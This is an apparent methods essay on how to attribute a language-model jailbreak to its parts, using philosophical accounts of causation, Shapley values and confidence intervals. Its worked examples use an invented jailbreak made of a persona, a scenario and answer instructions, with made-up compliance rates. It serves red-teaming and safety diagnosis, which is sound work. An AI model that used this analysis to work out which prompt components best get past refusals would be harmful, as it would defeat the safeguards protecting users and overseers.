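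Each step in a chain can depend on the one before it even when the last step doesn't depend on the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, so on Lewis's account the boulder caused his survival. Similarly, a model might receive a dangerous request in an encoding, decode it in its reasoning trace, notice the harm and refuse. The refusal depends on the decoding, and the decoding depends on the encoding, but the model would have refused the plain request too. Someone who traces a jailbreak through a model can therefore confirm every link and still be wrong about the whole chain, so they also need to test directly whether changing the first step changes the reply.

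Lewis was explaining what makes something one of an event's causes. People often call one of them "the" cause because it is unusual or because someone could have controlled it, but Lewis said he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) uses the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire. Mackie called the short circuit an inus condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Many parts of jailbreaks fit this description. A scenario may do nothing alone but be enough when combined with format instructions, and an entirely different prompt might also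 have worked.

A third account, by Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, uses equations. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and write 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The two possible cases are

both needed: fire = min(lightning, match)

either enough: fire = max(lightning, match)

In the first case, both events are causes under the but-for test. In the second, neither is, because either one alone would have burned the forest. Halpern and Pearl solve this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, in which some other factor differs from what actually happened. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. They allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

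In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) later tightened the restriction so that the other factors may only keep the values they actually had, which means one can't suppose the match was absent. On this version, the lightning and the match together cause the second fire, and each is only part of the cause. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account.

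These definitions differ on what counts as a cause, but all of them start from what would happen under different combinations of factors. A tester can measure that without choosing between the definitions.

### Three parts of one prompt

Take an invented jailbreak with a persona (A), a scenario (B) and answer instructions (C). A tester adds every combination of these parts to the same set of harmful requests and measures the compliance rate:

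| Parts present | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A | 4% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 12% |
| A and B | 14% |
| A and C | 16% |
| B and C | 62% |
| A, B and C | 74% |

The full prompt raises compliance from 2% to 74%, a gain of 72 points. Removing one part from the full prompt lowers compliance by 12 points for A, 58 for B and 60 for C. These drops add up to 130 points, far more than the gain. Adding one part to the plain request raises compliance by 2 points for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, which add up to only 20.

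The sums differ because B and C interact. If their effects added up, the two together would produce a rate of 2 + 8 + 10, or 20%. The actual rate is 62%, 42 points higher. The removal tests count this joint effect twice, because removing either part from the full prompt also removes it. The tests that add one part to the plain request leave it out, because it occurs only when both parts are present. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the same kind of interaction in real roleplay prompts.

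The size of an interaction depends on the scale. If we instead assume that each part multiplies the odds of compliance (the rate divided by one minus the rate), B and C together would produce a rate of about 43%. The interaction remains but is less than half as large, so a report should state the scale along with the number.

### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values, which come from the theory of games, are a way of dividing the 72 points so that the shares add up. One builds the full prompt by adding the parts one at a time, and gives each part the increase it produces when it arrives. Since this depends on the order, one averages over all the orders:

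| Order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 58 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 8 | 52 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 58 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 50 | 10 |
| **Average** | **6** | **32** | **34** |

In the first row, for example, A raises compliance from 2% to 4%, B raises it to 14%, and C raises it to 74%. The increases in every row add up to 72 percentage points, so the averages do too.

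*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to evaluate the contributions of jailbreak attacks. Shapley values are convenient for ranking many candidates, but the averaging is justified only if every order deserves equal weight and every combination makes sense as a prompt. For example, if the answer instructions refer to "the briefing above" and the briefing is in the scenario, removing the scenario makes the prompt confusing, and the compliance rate may reflect that confusion.

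The averages also don't show how the parts interact. Of the 72 points, A, B and C contribute 2, 8 and 10 on their own. B and C together add another 42, A and B add 2, A and C add 2, and all three together add 6 more. Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the parts involved, so B receives 8 + 21 + 1 + 2 = 32 points, of which 21 are half of an effect that B can't produce without C.

Suppose another prompt has three parts that don't interact and add 6, 32 and 34 points. Its Shapley values are the same as the first prompt's, but removing B lowers compliance from 74% to 42%, whereas removing B from the first prompt lowers it to 16%. Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell how far compliance would fall.

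The shares also depend on how finely the tester divides the prompt. Suppose C consists of two sentences that have no effect unless both are present. If the tester treats them as separate parts, the joint effects are split among more parts, and B's share falls from 32 to 24.5 points even though the prompt and the model are the same.

### When either factor would have been enough

Now suppose a jailbreak contains two other factors, D and E. The compliance rate is 2% with neither, 70% with D alone, 70% with E alone and 72% with both.

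In the but-for test, removing either D or E alone lowers compliance by only 2 points, to 70%. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither factor matters much, although together they raise compliance by 70 points. This is overdetermination, in which two or more factors are present and each would have produced the failure alone.

The tester can use the answer rates to estimate roughly how often either factor alone is enough to get an answer. Suppose the tester used 100 requests, and that adding a factor never turns an answer back into a refusal. The model answers 70 requests with D alone, 70 with E alone, and 72 with both. Every request it answers with one factor is then among those 72, so it must answer at least 68 requests (70 + 70 − 72) with either factor alone.

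One of those requests is like the forest fire in which either event was enough. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts D and E each as a cause, while Halpern's modified version counts the pair as the cause. Mackie thought ordinary language gives no clear answer in such cases. If two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, we hesitate to say of either that it caused his death.

Shapley values give D and E 35 points each. They would also give 35 each if both factors were needed, so that either alone left compliance at 2%. But the repairs differ, because a developer can stop most of the failures by dealing with one factor if both are needed, but has to deal with both if either is enough.

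Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does separate these cases. It depends on how many other things would have to change before a factor made the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + smallest number of other changes needed)

If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the responsibility of each voter who chose the winner is 1. D and E each have a responsibility of 1/2 when either alone is enough, and 1 when both are needed. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, these numbers don't behave like probabilities. They also don't add up to the size of the effect, so they can't replace the compliance rates.

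Two components inside a model can also mask each other, as the two attention heads do in the earlier example. When Mueller wrote in 2024, no one had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that components usually add to each other's effects, so each one can be detected. He still recommends testing combinations of components where possible, and both disabling a component where it is active and activating it where it is normally inactive.

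With prompts, this means adding each factor to the plain request as well as removing it from the full one. The two results together usually show what a tester can claim:

| Removing it from the full prompt | Adding it to the plain request | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | This factor is the cause, relative to this prompt. |
| Large effect | Small effect | It works only in combination, so name the combination. |
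| Small effect | Large effect | It is enough alone, but something else in the prompt is too. |
| Small effect | Small effect | There is no evidence yet that it matters. |

B and C belong in the second row, and D and E in the third. The last row can be misleading, because a factor might need one other part of the prompt to work while a different part makes it redundant. Only testing intermediate combinations would reveal this. Testing every combination takes 8 versions of the prompt for three parts and 1,024 for ten, so the tester may have to group the parts of a long prompt first.

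### When one failure hides another

Sometimes two factors are each enough to cause an outcome, but one acts before the other can. Philosophers call this preemption. In an example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about such cases led Lewis to revise his theory. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, and Halpern's definition gives the same result. But preventing the same thing from happening to another bottle would require stopping both Suzy and Billy.

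The same problem arises when researchers attribute each failure to the first stage that broke, as Kariyappa and Suh do with a model's reasoning about conflicting instructions. Suppose they attribute 100 failures to stage one, but in 40 of these a later stage would have failed even if stage one had worked. Repairing stage one perfectly would then prevent only 60 of the failures.

Suppose there are also 30 failures in which stage one works and a later stage breaks. Stage one accounts for 100 of the 130 labels, or 77%, but repairing it reduces failures by only 46%. The number labelled as later-stage failures rises from 30 to 70. A team might think its repair damaged the later stages, when it only exposed faults that were already there.

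*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) attributes each error to the first faulty stage in a three-stage process that translates text into formal logic and back. The system then repairs that stage, and the rule keeps problems from other stages out of the repair instructions. The rule also avoids blaming a stage for errors caused by bad input from the stage before it. It works well for deciding what to repair first, but the number of errors attributed to each stage doesn't predict how much repairing that stage will help.

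To find out whether later stages also have faults, the tester can correct the first stage by hand and let the model continue. For example, if the reasoning trace left out the system's rule, the tester adds the rule to the trace and has the model continue from there. If the model still breaks the rule in 40 of 100 cases, the later stages also have faults.

### Compared with what?

Even a correct causal claim depends on a comparison, so B has no single true effect. Adding B to the plain request has an effect of 8 points, while removing it from the full prompt has an effect of 58 points.

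Mackie called the range of cases being compared the causal field. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not before?", and exposure to radiation could be the answer. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?" Radiation can't be the answer to that question, because all the men were exposed to it.

People investigating the same jailbreak can disagree about its cause and both be right, because they are comparing it with different cases. A red-teamer asks why the model answered this prompt when it refused the plain request, so the answer has to be something in the prompt. A training team may ask why this model answered when last year's version refused the same prompt. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the team has to look at what changed in the model.

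The tester also has to decide what, if anything, replaces a removed part. Deleting a persona, replacing it with neutral text and replacing it with a character who would object can have three different effects. If a report mentions only "the effect of the persona", readers have to guess which one the tester measured.

Halpern and Pearl make a similar point about their own definition, which can show that one thing causes another only within a chosen model of the situation. Someone has to decide which factors to include and which to treat as background, and two closely related models may give different answers. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model is better. Halpern shows that if one adds variables to the forest-fire model that record whether the fire came from the lightning, the match or both, even the modified definition counts the lightning and the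 match each as a cause. In a jailbreak, adding a record of the language model's internal states could likewise change the verdict on D and E. That record may still not identify a single cause, since different sets of internal changes can each restore refusal.

### Could the difference be chance?

The rates so far have been exact, but real ones come from samples. If p and q are two compliance rates, each from a separate sample of n replies, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

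(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

Suppose each rate in the first example comes from 100 replies. Removing A, the persona, lowers compliance from 74% to 62%, and the 95% confidence interval for this 12-point effect runs from about −1 to 25 points. The persona may therefore have no effect. The intervals for B and C are 47 to 69 points and 49 to 71 points, so both clearly matter, but we can't tell from these data which matters more. With 1,000 replies per version, A's interval would shrink to about 8 to 16 points.

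Interactions are harder to measure because they combine the errors of more rates. The 42-point interaction between B and C depends on four rates, and its interval is 29 to 55. The extra 6 points that appear only with all three parts depend on all eight rates, and their interval is −13 to 25. Even with 1,000 replies per version, that interval would barely exclude or barely include zero. Failing to detect a three-way interaction in a small sample is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

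Testing every version on the same requests usually helps, because some requests are harder to get answered than others and pairing removes that variation. Suppose that adding A to the other two parts turns 15 refusals into answers and 3 answers into refusals. The net effect is still 12 points, but the interval for paired data is 4 to 20, which excludes zero.

Replies also vary from run to run, so *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) ran each jailbreak test five times with different random seeds and reported 95% intervals. Repeated runs can't show how the result would change with different requests, so a tester needs more requests as well as more runs.

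### From one case to a general claim

Halpern distinguishes claims about a particular event, such as "David's smoking caused his cancer", from general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". A diagnosis usually starts with a claim about a particular event and is most useful if it leads to a general one.

General causal claims are easy to misread because, as Lewis pointed out, a sentence of the form "these events cause those events" has several meanings. "Fictional scenarios cause jailbreaks" could mean that at least one scenario has caused a jailbreak, that every jailbreak has a scenario among its causes, or that every scenario causes some jailbreak. A single well-tested case supports only the first claim, which is hardly worth publishing, and the other two are almost certainly false.

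People usually mean something closer to Mackie's reading of "eating sweets causes tooth decay". Some people eat sweets and keep their teeth, and teeth also decay for other reasons. On his reading, the claim is that, among people with their own teeth, sweets are part of some combination of conditions that is enough to cause decay. Similarly, the claim here would be that, in a stated group of models, scenarios are part of some combination that is enough to make a model comply.

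To support a general claim, a tester has to vary whatever the claim generalises over. A thousand requests inside one scenario give a precise result for that scenario but almost no evidence about others. A claim about scenarios in general has to be tested on many scenarios, and a claim about language models on many models. Averages can also mislead. If a persona raises compliance by 30 points in one model and lowers it by 6 in another, the average effect is a 12-point increase, which describes neither model.

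Inferring the cause of a particular failure from a general result is also risky. Suppose the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the tester uses the same 100 requests throughout. The model answers 74 with the full prompt and 62 without A. At least 12 of the 74 failures depended on A, but as many as 38 could have, because removing A may have stopped some failures while causing others. The tester can't tell from these two rates whether A caused the failure on request 31, and has to look up what happened to that request without A. If replies vary from run to run, the tester has to repeat that comparison and can at most estimate how much A changed the probability of a harmful answer.

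### A form for reporting the result

For the first invented prompt, the best short answer is that the scenario and the answer instructions caused the failure together. Naming either alone would be misleading, and naming all three parts would claim more for the persona than the data support. The longer answer fits in five entries, filled in here with 100 separate replies for each version:

| Entry | What it should contain | The invented prompt |
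|---|---|---|
| Level | Prompt, computation inside the model, or training | Prompt |
| Contrast | The comparison case, what replaced the missing part, and what stayed the same | Full prompt against the same prompt with one part deleted; same model, system message and temperature |
| Effect with interval | The change in compliance for each factor, with both rates | Without B, 74% falls to 16%: 58 points (47 to 69). Without C, to 14%: 60 points (49 to 71). Without A, to 62%: 12 points (−1 to 25) |
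| Interactions tested | The combinations the tester ran, including any that showed nothing | All eight. B and C together add 42 points beyond their separate effects (29 to 55). The three-way effect is unclear |
| Rivals not excluded | Other explanations that fit the same results | Length of the prompt; the particular wording of B and C; whether the model recognised the harm |

The last entry should rarely be empty. Replacing B with neutral text could rule out length as a cause here, but tests that change only the prompt can't settle whether the model recognised the harm.
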